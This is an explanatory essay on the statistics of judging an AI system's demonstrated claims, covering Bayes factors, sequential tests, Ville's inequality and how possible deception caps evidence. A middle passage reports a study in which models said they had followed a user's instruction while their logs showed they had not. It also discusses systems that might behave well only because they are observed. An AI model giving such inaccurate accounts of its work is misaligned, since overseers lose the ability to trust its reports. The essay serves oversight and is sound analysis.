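# How much evidence a human overseer can extract from an AI system's demonstration of a claim

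## What it means for an AI to demonstrate a claim

AI systems make claims that people cannot immediately confirm, such as that a proof is correct or that the system can forecast something no human can. The overseer is the person who must decide whether to accept such a claim. A demonstration is anything the overseer can observe the system do or produce, beyond asserting the claim, that the system or its maker offers as support. It might be a run of forecasts, a working program or a test score. How much a demonstration should change a careful overseer's confidence in the claim is an old question in the theory of evidence, and it becomes hard when the overseer starts out thinking the claim is almost certainly false.

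A bare assertion is evidence, but often weak evidence, because a system can produce the words "I can do this" about as easily when they are false as when they are true. A demonstration is stronger evidence the harder it would have been for the system to produce if its claim were false. A complete proof is stronger still, because the overseer can check every step, and if every step holds, the conclusion must be true. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, points out that the ancient Greeks used "demonstration" to mean this kind of deductive conclusion, modeled on geometry. He argues that observation cannot provide the same certainty, since nobody can be sure of having all the data. Most of what an AI can show falls between assertion and proof, although some results, such as the factors of a large number, are so easy to check that it hardly matters who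 found them.

A good demonstration depends on what the system is claiming. If the claim is about the world, such as that a certain compound binds to a certain protein, the overseer can in principle test the compound without relying on the AI. If the claim is about an ability, the natural way to demonstrate it is to perform the task, and success is strong evidence when neither luck nor trickery could easily have produced it.

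Claims of inability are much harder to demonstrate. Suppose a system or its maker says that the system cannot break into a secured network. No single performance can show this, because a failed attempt could mean that the system lacks the skill, that it did not try, or that its testers did not find the right instructions. The overseer therefore has to look at failures across many different, serious attempts to elicit the skill.

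Claims about the system's own aims are even harder to demonstrate, because a system with good aims and a system with a reason to appear to have them would both behave well in front of an overseer. *weak evidence is common*, a short online essay, gives a human example in which someone asks the author "are you evil?" and the author answers "no". An evil person would most likely give the same answer, so the reply shifts the odds by less than a factor of two.

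### Bayes' rule in odds form

That last figure comes from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the overseer's odds before the demonstration, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the demonstration if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Nearly all the room for improvement is in the denominator. Raising the first probability from 90% to 99.99% increases the ratio by only about 11%, while lowering the second from 10% to 0.1% makes the ratio 100 times larger.

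Turing used the ratio to break ciphers and called it the "factor" in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a paper from the Second World War that the British authorities declassified only recently. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces the ratio to Johann Lambert in 1760. Because a cipher could involve thousands of factors, Turing added their logarithms. His wartime statistical assistant, I. J. Good, called the logarithm the "weight of evidence", a name the philosopher C. S. Peirce had used in 1878. According to *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979), Turing's unit was the ban, named after the town of Banbury, where printers produced the scoring sheets, and the bit came into use much later. One bit of evidence doubles the odds. A tenth of a ban is about a third of a bit, which Good thought was roughly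 the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive intuitively.

Turing's own example can be worked in bits. A man has died, and the theory is that he died of heart failure, as one man in five does (Turing admitted that his facts were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate"). The prior odds are therefore 1 to 4, or minus 2 bits. The man died in his bed, which is 8/3 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. His father died of heart failure, a factor of 2.4, and the man's bedroom was on the ground floor, a factor of 10. The product of the three factors is 64, or 6 bits, which brings the total to 4 bits, or odds of 16 to 1. Adding the bits from the three facts is valid only if the facts are independent both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. If men who sleep on the ground floor die in bed more often whatever the cause, the sum counts some of the evidence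 twice.

Suppose an AI system claims it can predict a certain yes-or-no event correctly nine times in ten, when everyone else does no better than chance. This claim about its ability also implies that the event is predictable, which is a claim about the world. The overseer gives the system's claim a probability of one in a million.

| Probability the overseer wants to reach | Evidence needed, starting from one in a million |
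|---|---|
| 50% | 19.9 bits |
| 90% | 23.1 bits |
| 99% | 26.6 bits |
| 99.9% | 29.9 bits |

If a claim starts with a probability of one in a million, the overseer needs about 20 bits of evidence, a likelihood ratio of a million, to reach even odds. A demonstration that provides 10 bits is strong by everyday standards, but it leaves the claim at about one in a thousand. The overseer should still keep those 10 bits, since they count in full if more evidence arrives later.

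A small theorem of Turing's shows why the bar should be high. Good reports Turing's observation that the factor against a true hypothesis is exactly one on average. So if the AI is merely guessing, the factor in favour of its claim averages one over all the results that guessing could produce. Because the factor is never negative, it can then reach a million at most one time in a million. Twenty bits of evidence, a factor of about a million, will therefore very rarely favour a false claim, provided that the overseer has the probabilities right and that luck is the only other explanation. The second condition is the harder one to meet, because error and deception also limit what the evidence can show.

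### What makes a claim extraordinary

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in 1979, in a discussion of topics such as levitation and alien visitors. He did not define "extraordinary", but people commonly read the maxim as Bayes' rule in words, where an extraordinary claim has very low prior odds and extraordinary evidence has a likelihood ratio large enough to overcome them.

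Deming uses a stricter definition. He traces the idea to David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles and concludes that a claim is extraordinary only when a massive amount of existing evidence directly contradicts it. It is extraordinary to claim that a piece of lead will hang in the air when someone lets go of it, because people have watched lead fall countless times. It was never extraordinary to claim that someone could build a heavier-than-air flying machine, because the stones people had seen fall had neither engines nor wings. A claim is not extraordinary just because it is new or disagrees with the consensus. Deming worries that people use the maxim to smother new ideas. He cites geologists who dismissed the hypothesis of a comet or asteroid impact 12,900 years ago as an "extraordinary claim", although iridium and glass spherules in the sediment supported it.

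This standard seems too generous to the forecasting claim. Under it, the claim might not be extraordinary even if a thousand human forecasters had tried and failed to predict the event, because the system may differ from them as an aeroplane differs from a stone. But a thousand failures would suggest that the event may have no pattern for anyone to find, and an overseer who ignored them would be wasting information.

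Deming's way of balancing the evidence is also doubtful as arithmetic, because it counts observations when what matters is how probable each one is under each theory. He takes from Hume the rule that a million observations of falling lead call for a million and one of floating lead. But if lead floated once in every million drops, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing no exception in a million drops, so a million ordinary falls count against that claim by less than 2 bits. One floating piece, if the observer could trust the observation, would refute the theory that lead always falls.

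Deming has a point about the origin of the low number. A prior of one in a million is poorly supported if it rests only on the overseer's surprise. Turing showed how to do somewhat better. Three messages in an unfamiliar cipher all had the letters V and G in the 17th and 18th places, and he wanted the probability that this was a rule. He guessed a 1 in 500 chance that there was a rule of that type, 1 in 15 that it applied to those two places, and 1 in 676 that it specified that pair of letters, which multiply to about 1 in 5,000,000. The three matching messages then supplied about 28 bits of evidence and brought the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour of a rule. An overseer could build the prior for the forecasting claim in the same way, for instance by multiplying a one in a thousand chance that the event is predictable to that degree by a one in a thousand chance that this system has found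 out how to predict it. Both numbers would still be guesses, but other people could dispute each one.

Turing warned that his calculation compared only a fixed rule with pure chance, and that both explanations might be wrong. The pair could have held for that day only, or it could have stood for a common pair such as TH. He wrote that one should always keep in mind "the possibility of there being other theories not yet suggested."

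Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, a page from an online reference work on reasoning, gives two reasons to lower a claim's prior: complexity or precise detail that nothing yet supports, and conflict with deep, causal regularities. The size of the consequences is not one of them. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat however expensive a warmer planet would be. Likewise, if an AI says that it has found a flaw in a cipher that every bank uses, the damage the flaw could do makes it no less likely to exist. High stakes still call for more checking, because a wrong verdict does more harm. An overseer who would normally settle for 99% confidence may insist on 99.9%, which by the table above takes 3.3 more bits of evidence with the same prior.

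Arbital treats a motive to lie similarly. Many people own flats in New York, so a stranger's offer to rent one out is an ordinary claim, even though the stranger may be running a scam. The motive makes the stranger's word weaker evidence but doesn't change the prior. An overseer who lowers both the prior and the weight of the evidence counts the same suspicion twice.

Popular opinion is a harder case. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, applies the maxim to claims that "most observers regard as extraordinary", including the view that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction or comparable disaster. Deming would object, and Arbital also leaves the number of believers out of the prior. Still, informed people's disbelief can be evidence against a claim if they would probably have believed it had it been true. The strength of that evidence depends on how well placed they are to know, and they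 may not be at all well placed to judge a new ability of a new AI system. The opposite mistake is to demand extraordinary evidence for a claim that is merely unwelcome. Arbital's *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* calls this motivated scepticism.

### Is strong evidence common?

Mark Xu's essay *Strong Evidence Is Common* argues that people receive twenty bits of evidence all the time. Someone once asked Xu his name, and he answered "Mark Xu". He guesses that this person would then have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said the same. The prior odds of that name are generously one to a million, so his answer had a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits. He makes similar claims about a Wikipedia page that names a country's capital and a person who says "I can juggle". He suspects that people who work through Bayes' rule explicitly drift needlessly towards middling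 probabilities.

An AI's bare word is not enough to lift the forecasting claim past even odds, even though two words can carry 24 bits when a person gives their name. The difference is in how likely we would be to hear the same words if they were false. Suppose one speaker in twenty gives a false name, which could be any of a million or so. Then a person who is not called Mark Xu says "Mark Xu" with a probability of about one in 20 million. Nearly all of the 24 bits come from the number of false names a speaker could give. False claims of forecasting ability don't vary in this way, because a system that lacked the ability, and was boasting or wrong about itself, would produce the same sentence as a system that had it. If one in a hundred systems without the ability would do so, the sentence is worth at most a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits, which raises a probability of one in a million to one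 in ten thousand.

*Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) makes a related distinction about witnesses. Someone who reports the winning number of a fair lottery loses no credibility, since the number is improbable only because it is specific. Other improbable reports can make a witness less credible, though McGrew adds that even these may substantially confirm what the witness says, and that agreement between independent witnesses can restore the credibility one of them lost. As an example of a report that reduces credibility, one reader of Xu's essay said that a stranger who introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's founding prime minister, would immediately arouse suspicion.

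Several of Xu's other readers suspected a trick in the argument. Duncan Sabien flatly denied that the assertion alone carried 24 bits. Guy Srinivasan suggested that the most important bits are the few that settle whether the speaker is acting in good faith, and that they are easy to overlook in such a large total. Marcello Herreshoff argued that huge likelihood ratios often raise a hypothesis from obscurity to serious consideration, but seldom raise a serious hypothesis to near-certainty. If one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfect forgery, inspecting a driving licence could not make anyone more than 99.9% sure of the holder's identity. Ronny Fernandez thought that most truly extraordinary claims start with a probability far below one in a million, so 24 bits would not be enough to make them credible.

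Xu's arithmetic holds for the case he chose, but the critics show that it doesn't extend to speakers with a reason to mislead. *weak evidence is common* puts the boundary in about the right place: strong evidence is common when sources are mostly honest and the prior is tiny because there were thousands of possible answers, while weak evidence is common when the source may well lie or be stupid, especially on yes-or-no questions. An AI's statement about its own abilities or aims usually answers a yes-or-no question.

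Juggling is the exception among Xu's examples, because the claim is a yes-or-no matter and people tend to believe it. A listener who thinks that one person in a hundred can juggle, and who ends up at odds of 10 to 1 that the speaker can, has received about 10 bits of evidence from the assertion alone. Few people lie about juggling, presumably because they expect to be asked to demonstrate it.

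## How much evidence a short and noisy demonstration can carry

A juggler can demonstrate his skill in a few seconds. A forecaster takes longer, because a system that guesses at yes-or-no events will still be right half the time. If the system commits to each forecast before the event, someone records every result, and nobody can cheat, the overseer can work out in advance roughly how many forecasts she will need to test the claim.

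A correct call has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 if the system is guessing. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1.8, or 0.85 bits. A wrong call has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5, or minus 2.32 bits, so one miss cancels nearly three hits. If the claim is true, there will be about nine hits for every miss, and the average weight of evidence per call is

0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits

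Statisticians call this average the Kullback-Leibler divergence, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951. If P(x) is the probability of a result x when the claim is true, and Q(x) is its probability when the claim is false, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible result of one trial. The divergence is zero when both hypotheses predict exactly the same results, and positive otherwise. Swapping the two hypotheses changes its value. If the system is guessing, half of its calls are misses and the evidence averages minus 0.74 bits a call, so a false claim loses ground faster than a true one gains it.

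The average is taken over logarithms because likelihood ratios from successive trials multiply, so their logarithms add up and settle down to an average. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) gives this reason and credits it to a 1956 paper by John Kelly. An overseer who averaged the raw ratios would get 1.64 per call for a true claim, and might expect a ratio of 55 billion after 50 calls. A typical run, with 45 hits, gives 98 million. The larger figure comes mostly from rare runs with hardly any misses.

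### Counting the trials

The number of calls needed is the evidence the overseer needs divided by the average evidence per call. The last column of the table below assumes that the record-keeper gets one result in ten wrong, at random. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time then appears to be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a guesser still appears to be right half the time. This reduces the average evidence per call from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

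| Probability the overseer wants to reach | Evidence needed, starting from one in a million | Calls needed, perfect record | Calls needed, one result in ten misrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.9 bits | 38 | 62 |
| 90% | 23.1 bits | 44 | 72 |
| 99% | 26.6 bits | 50 | 83 |
| 99.9% | 29.9 bits | 56 | 93 |

Greater initial scepticism adds fairly little to the evidence an overseer needs. An overseer who started at one in a billion rather than one in a million would need only 19 more calls, if they were recorded without error. Noise in the record matters more. A 10% error rate destroys 40% of the evidence, because the overseer can't tell the recorder's mistakes from the system's. A perfect forecaster recorded with that error rate would look exactly like a nine-in-ten forecaster recorded without error.

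The overseer also needs to know that the record is noisy. If she takes it to be perfect, she will count each recorded miss too heavily against the claim, and a true claim will need about 96 calls instead of 83 to reach 99%. The mistake is far worse when a system claims never to be wrong. A single hit misrecorded as a miss then has a likelihood ratio of zero, and no number of later successes can raise the claim's probability above zero. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call this "betting the farm" and advise statisticians never to do it.

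The counts in the table are averages, and luck can change the result of a single demonstration a good deal. If the record has no errors, 45 hits in 50 calls raise the claim's probability to almost exactly 99%, but a forecaster who really is right 90% of the time has only a 62% chance of doing at least that well. About one time in eight, that forecaster will get 42 or fewer right, which leaves the claim's probability at 12% or lower. An overseer who wants a 95% chance of bringing a true claim to 99% needs 77 calls.

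Luck can also shorten the demonstration, but only to a point. A call can provide at most 0.85 bits, the amount from a hit (0.71 with the noisy record), so even a flawless run must last 32 calls to reach 99%, and a true nine-in-ten forecaster would have such a run only about 3% of the time. Most of this limit comes from the question being asked. When guessing works half the time, even a perfect forecaster's hit provides only one bit. If the event had 1,000 equally likely outcomes instead of two, and the system claimed to name the right one nine times in ten, each hit would have a likelihood ratio of 900, and three hits would raise a one-in-a-million claim above 99%. An overseer who has time for only a few trials should therefore ask for something that is very hard to get right by chance.

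### Pass marks

Many demonstrations have a pass mark, and the choice of mark greatly affects how much evidence a pass provides. The next table is for 50 calls with a perfect record. Its last column gives the probability that the claim is true for an overseer who knows only that the system passed.

| Pass mark | Chance that a true nine-in-ten forecaster passes | Chance that a guesser passes | Probability of the claim after a pass |
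|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 99% | 1 in 84,000 | 8% |
| 43 of 50 | 88% | 1 in 9.5 million | 89% |
| 45 of 50 | 62% | 1 in 475 million | 99.7% |

Only one guesser in 84,000 would reach the pass mark of 40. But the overseer initially gave the claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true, so a score that just reaches the mark still leaves it probably false.

The Chernoff-Stein lemma, a standard result in information theory, gives the best rate at which longer tests can reduce such errors. Suppose the overseer fixes the risk that she is willing to run of rejecting a true claim, at 10% for example. Among all the tests of n independent trials that keep to that risk, the smallest possible chance of accepting a false claim shrinks roughly as

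2^(−n × D(P‖Q))

where "roughly" means that the exponent per trial approaches D(P‖Q) as n grows. In the running example a guesser's chance of passing falls by a factor of a thousand for every 19 extra calls, or every 31 with the noisy record. It is easy to see where the exponent comes from. Over n trials, the evidence for a true claim settles near n × D(P‖Q) bits, so the pass mark has to be near there too, and a result that carries that many bits is 2^(n × D(P‖Q)) times rarer when the claim is false. No cleverer way of scoring the same calls can improve on this rate.

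If the overseer instead holds the chance of accepting a false claim constant, her risk of rejecting a true one shrinks at the rate set by the reverse divergence, 0.74 bits per call. At that rate, the risk falls by a factor of about a thousand every 14 calls.

### What gets lost in a report

An overseer who hears only that the system passed knows less than one who saw the score, and a general theorem covers such losses. It uses mutual information, which is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a claim C and a demonstration D it is

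I(C; D) = H(C) − H(C | D)

Here H(C) is the overseer's uncertainty about the claim beforehand, measured in bits, and H(C | D) is the uncertainty she expects to have left after the demonstration. The data processing inequality then states that if somebody produces a report R from the demonstration alone,

I(C; R) ≤ I(C; D)

A summary, score or explanation made from a demonstration cannot contain more information about the claim than the demonstration itself. This is because such a report groups together results that the overseer could otherwise have told apart. Its likelihood ratio is an average of theirs, weighted by how likely each result would be if the claim were false.

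The inequality applies on average, so a particular report can still make a particular result look stronger than it is. Suppose the system got exactly 45 of 50. That score is worth 26.6 bits, but the true statement that it got "at least 45" is worth 28.1 bits to an overseer who knows nothing more, because the system might have got 48 or 50. The same statement would lead her to underestimate the evidence when the system did get 50. If the system could choose a flattering description each time, she would also need to allow for that choice.

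Much of the evidence can be lost when an AI system reports on its own work. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what systems said they had done with logs of their tool use. In the main task, the user wanted the system to open each of 50 files individually rather than process them in a batch. Under the default wording, six models released in 2024 and 2025 did this in none of the 60 sessions, although their text indicated compliance at least 90% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions but never complied.

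These figures limit how much evidence the systems' agreement provided. If a system says "yes" in at least nine of every ten sessions in which it ignores the instruction, a "yes" can favour compliance by a factor of at most 1.1, or 0.15 bits. The log was almost conclusive evidence of whether the system had complied.

Nine people with no special expertise then read only the text of 29 items from the experiments. Their majority verdict identified none of the 15 sessions in which the system had complied. Shin argues from the data processing inequality that nobody could reliably detect the gap from text alone. The inequality shows only that a reader can't get more information from the text than it contains. Shin's conclusion that the text contains no information about the hidden part of the behaviour depends on an added assumption that this part is statistically independent of the text.

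The human verdicts don't establish that assumption either. Raters who got nothing from the text and picked at random among the three verdicts would probably have got a few of the 15 right, so a score of zero suggests that the raters leaned towards a wrong verdict. Language models that judged the same items scored between 40% and 53% on average. That isn't much evidence that they could read the signs, since always answering "compliant" would have scored 52%.

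This preprint has a single author, Shin, and its exact rates should be treated with some caution. The rates also depended heavily on wording. An explicit order not to read in batches brought Claude Sonnet 4 to full compliance, while GPT-4o stayed at zero. Even so, an overseer who can get the log should clearly prefer it to the system's account of what it did.

Explanations are still useful, because the inequality concerns what an ideal reasoner could extract. A real overseer may learn more from two clear pages than from ten thousand lines of log that she has no time to read. If the AI draws on knowledge that the demonstration did not reveal, the explanation can also contain new evidence, though she must then weigh it as the AI's testimony. Discarding information is sometimes wise too. Ramdas and colleagues quote a remark by Turing, from about 1941, that a probability can be extremely difficult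 to estimate from all the evidence, so it may be better to use only part of it. For example, a score out of 50 is easier to assess than 50 calls that each come with a page of reasoning.

### Why the expected gain is so small

Mutual information gives an odd answer when the claim is extraordinary. If the overseer gives the claim a probability p, her uncertainty is

H = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

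If p is one in a million, her uncertainty is about 0.00002 bits. A demonstration can't remove more uncertainty than that, so this is the most she can learn on average from any demonstration. Yet 36 correct calls in a row would carry 30 bits of evidence.

Both numbers are right, and they measure different things. The 30 bits describe one particular outcome and how far it would move the odds. The 0.00002 bits are an average over all the outcomes, weighted by how likely the overseer thinks they are. She thinks there are 999,999 chances in a million that the system is guessing, and in nearly all of those cases the demonstration just confirms what she already believed. The remaining one time in a million it can turn a near-impossibility into a near-certainty. That would be a gain of about 20 bits, and a millionth of 20 bits is 0.00002. (The gain is 20 bits rather than 30 because once the claim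 is almost certain there is hardly anything left to learn about it.)

So the overseer should expect the demonstration to fail, but it may still be worth watching. Fifty calls may take few resources, and a system that could really predict the event might be very valuable.

### Stopping early

If the system missed ten of the first twenty calls, completing all fifty would be a waste of time, since the evidence would already stand at about minus 15 bits. An overseer who watches the results come in will want to stop when the answer seems clear. Stopping this way is a well-known source of error in conventional significance tests. Such a test typically rejects the guessing hypothesis if guessing would produce a score that extreme less than 5% of the time, but the 5% applies to a single look after a fixed number of trials. If a researcher looks after every trial and continues until the score is significant,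 even a guesser will eventually reach significance.

Ramdas and colleagues trace warnings about using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data back to William Feller, who saw this happening in research on extra-sensory perception in 1940. Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Despite these warnings, in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

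Abraham Wald offered a better method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The overseer sets two limits in advance and updates the likelihood ratio after each call. She accepts the claim if the ratio reaches the upper limit, rejects it if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise asks for another call. For the forecasting claim, she might set the upper limit at 99 million, which would raise the claim's probability to 99%, and the lower limit at 1/100. A true nine-in-ten forecaster would need about 50 calls on average to be accepted, while a guesser would typically be rejected after about ten. She would wrongly reject a true claim at most one time in a hundred.

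According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential analysis*, no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test has a shorter average length, whichever hypothesis is true. In the article's comparison for a continuous random process, Wald's test needs on average little more than half as many observations as the best fixed-length test when both error rates are 3% or less. If the two rates are equal and approach zero, the fraction falls to a quarter.

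The overseer may not want to commit to limits in advance, and she doesn't have to. The French mathematician Jean Ville had already proved in 1939 that if a claim is false, the probability that its likelihood ratio ever reaches K is at most 1/K. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Each call by a guesser multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.8 or by 0.2, with equal probability. The average factor is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. So wherever the ratio stands now, its expected value after the next call is the same. (This works for any pair of hypotheses, because the average of P(x)/Q(x) when the claim is false is Σ Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) = 1.)
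2. The ratio starts at 1. Suppose the overseer stops as soon as it reaches K, or after n calls if it has not reached K by then. Further calls would not have changed the expected value, so stopping doesn't change it either, and the expected value of the ratio when she stops is still 1.
3. The ratio is never negative, and it is at least K in every run that reached K. Therefore 1 ≥ K × (the probability of reaching K within n calls), and that probability is at most 1/K. Since this is true for every n, it remains true however long she continues.

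*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains the result in terms of gambling, where the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. Turing's theorem about the average factor gives the same bound for a single look at the evidence. Ville's inequality extends it to the highest value the ratio ever reaches, so the bound holds even if the system chooses when to stop, as long as the overseer counts every call from the first.

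The bound is also close to the true probability. In the running example, the ratio is at most 1.8K when it crosses K, so a guesser who could continue forever would reach K with a probability between 1/(1.8K) and 1/K. A limit on the number of calls lowers that probability. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an overseer who commits to such a limit can use a somewhat lower threshold for the same risk of error, but may lose the guarantee if she then goes past the limit.

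The bound limits how often a guesser would reach a given ratio, which is different from the probability that the claim is false. Suppose a million systems claim to forecast the event, but only one can. If the overseer accepts any system whose ratio reaches a million, she should expect to accept that one and up to one guesser. A ratio of a million therefore leaves her near even odds that the system can forecast the event, as Bayes' rule requires.

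Statisticians now use a more general form of the likelihood ratio, the e-value. An e-value is a non-negative quantity computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test (here, that the system is guessing) is true. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives the ordinary likelihood ratio as the simplest example. An e-value can also be read as the result of a bet in which someone who doubts that the system is guessing stakes one pound at odds that would be fair if it were. The e-value is the number of pounds she ends up with. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* suggests that multiplying the stake by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be considered conclusive. Those larger factors may be enough for an ordinary hypothesis, but they are far too small for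 the forecasting claim.

E-values are useful to an overseer because she can easily combine them. She can multiply e-values from successive rounds of testing, even if earlier results led her to change the questions, provided that she fixes each bet before she sees the outcome. She can also average e-values that come from the same data. Suppose the system claims only to do "better than chance". The overseer could average the likelihood ratios for hit rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If one of those rates is right, she loses at most 2 bits of evidence by not knowing which, because the average is at least a quarter of the largest ratio. At least one protocol for reviewing AI work uses e-values for such reasons.

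### Three assumptions

These results all assume that the overseer has the right probabilities. Suppose the event happens on 60% of days and the system always answers "yes". It has no skill, but if the overseer assumes that guessing works half the time, each call multiplies the expected likelihood ratio by 1.16 instead of 1. After 50 calls the expected ratio is about 1,700, and Ville's bound no longer holds. If she knew the 60% base rate, she could correct the calculation, and a system that really is right nine times in ten would then need about 81 calls to reach 99%.

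She can also go wrong by considering too few hypotheses. If a system is right eight times in ten, its results fit the nine-in-ten claim better than they fit guessing, and each call favours the claim by 0.21 bits on average. After about 124 calls, an overseer who compared only those two hypotheses would be 99% sure of the nine-in-ten claim, even though it is false, and more trials of the same kind would only make her surer. Turing had this danger in mind when he warned about theories not yet suggested. Here the mistake would at least be easy to notice, because the hit rate would be close to 80%.

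The trial counts also assume that the calls are independent. Ville's inequality doesn't require independence if the overseer uses the right probability for each call given the earlier ones, but she may not know that two calls are related. Suppose the 50 calls depend on just ten events, each of which decides five of them. A guesser who gives the same answer to all five related questions will get all 50 right one time in 1,024. An overseer who counted 50 independent hits would calculate 42 bits of evidence and put the odds at nearly six million to one in favour of the claim. The run provides only as much evidence as ten independent hits, or 8.5 bits, which leaves the odds at almost 3,000 to one against.

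Finally, the overseer has to see every attempt. Ville's inequality protects her from a system that stops a run when the evidence favors its claim, but not from one that makes several runs and shows her only the best.

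## Why possible error and deception cap the evidence

Seeing every attempt protects the overseer from a selective record, but a false claim can still produce a good score in other ways. The system might have found the results before it committed to its forecasts. A software bug might copy outcomes into the forecast column, or an employee of the company that built the system might tidy up the record. Let e be the probability that error or deception would produce the demonstration if the claim were false. Luck can only add to this, so

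P(demonstration | claim false) ≥ e

The probability of the demonstration if the claim is true cannot be more than 1. Therefore

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/e

This limit is the demonstration's ceiling, and it does not depend on the number of trials. Longer tests make lucky runs rarer, but a person who can alter 50 results can usually alter 500. Ville's inequality does not account for such tampering because it bounds only the probability of misleading results arising by chance.

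Let e be the chance that error or deception would produce the same evidence if the claim were false. If e is one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000, or about 10 bits, and a claim that starts at one in a million can rise no higher than about one in a thousand. When luck was the only other explanation, 45 hits in 50 calls brought the same claim to 99%. But suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that, if the system had no ability, somebody would doctor the record to show 90% accuracy. The ratio then falls from 98 million to just under 1,000, and another 5,000 calls would not raise it above 1,000. To reach 99%, the overseer needs an e of about one in 99 million or less.

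Experience alone can hardly justify an e as low as one in 99 million. Suppose the overseer knew of 1,000 systems that lacked the ability they claimed, and none had given a convincing demonstration. If e were 3 in 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance that all of them would fail. By the same arithmetic, she would need to know of about 300 million such failures before she could put e at one in 99 million, so she has to justify a low e by the way the demonstration works.

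### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied this reasoning to an experiment in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability theory. In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, tested whether Gloria Stewart could tell which of five cards another person had in mind. Guessing would succeed one time in five, so chance predicts 7,420 hits in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and his co-author Frederick Bateman reported 9,410 hits, 25.8 standard deviations above that prediction.

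A success rate of 25.4% isn't much better than 20%, and each guess carried only about 0.012 bits of evidence. But 37,100 guesses add up to some 450 bits. The likelihood ratio for telepathy of just that strength, against pure chance, is about 1 followed by 136 zeros. (Jaynes warned that the usual normal approximation would have inflated even this figure by more than eight orders of magnitude, because it is unreliable so far from the average.)

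Jaynes put his prior probability for telepathy at about one in ten billion. If telepathy and chance had been the only possible explanations, the experiment would have overcome that prior by a factor of more than 10^100. Yet he did not believe in telepathy, because he could think of perhaps a hundred other explanations that were not too far-fetched. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, or Mrs Stewart might have tricked the experimenters for fun, using a small mirror. The experimenters might have left out her bad days or made up the whole thing. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive, because the difference does not matter to a reader deciding what to believe.

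Suppose that deception of some kind had a prior probability of one in a thousand (the figure is only for illustration) and could produce 9,410 hits about as easily as real telepathy could. The data all but eliminate chance, so its probability passes to the two remaining explanations in proportion to their priors:

P(telepathy | data) ≈ P(telepathy) / (P(telepathy) + P(deception))

The probability of deception rises from 0.1% to 99.99999%, and that of telepathy from one in ten billion to one in ten million. Deception is ten million times as probable as telepathy both before the first guess and after the last.

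If deception and telepathy predict the data equally well, as Jaynes assumed, the data should have raised his belief in telepathy by a factor of 1,000, the most the ceiling allows. He therefore slightly overstated the case when he wrote that the evidence had the opposite effect on his beliefs from the one its advocates intended. But he was right that almost all the probability goes to deception, and that more sensational data of the same kind would not help. To persuade him, the experimenters would have had to make deception, in total, less probable than telepathy.

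This reasoning can also lead people to reject true reports, as Jaynes admitted. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky, and they changed their minds only after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. Jaynes met the same disbelief when he and G. L. Bretthorst developed a statistical method for analysing magnetic resonance signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought their colleagues would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but the real figure made him and Bretthorst look like charlatans. They won people over by giving away the programs, so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

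### What Soal had done

Soal's work had convinced some careful people. According to *S.G. Soal* (Scott, 1988), the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad published a 15-page discussion of Soal's earlier tests with another subject, Basil Shackleton, under the title "The Experimental Establishment of Telepathic Precognition". Those tests took 40 sessions and had many witnesses. At the end of each session, the experimenters copied the score sheets by hand and mailed the copies to Broad.

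The case against Soal took decades to build. One participant, Gretl Albert, reported during the experiments that she had seen him changing ones into fours and fives on the score sheets. Soal kept her report out of print until 1960 by threatening to sue for libel. In 1973 Scott and a colleague found statistical signs of those changes in three of the 40 sessions, including the one Albert had attended, but most parapsychologists still defended him.

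They gave up after Betty Markwick published her study of Broad's copies in 1978. Soal's supposedly random target lists contained repeated runs of up to 25 digits, and some of the repeats had extra digits inserted, nearly all of which were hits. Without the extra digits, according to *The ESP Experiments of Soal*, the scores fall to chance.

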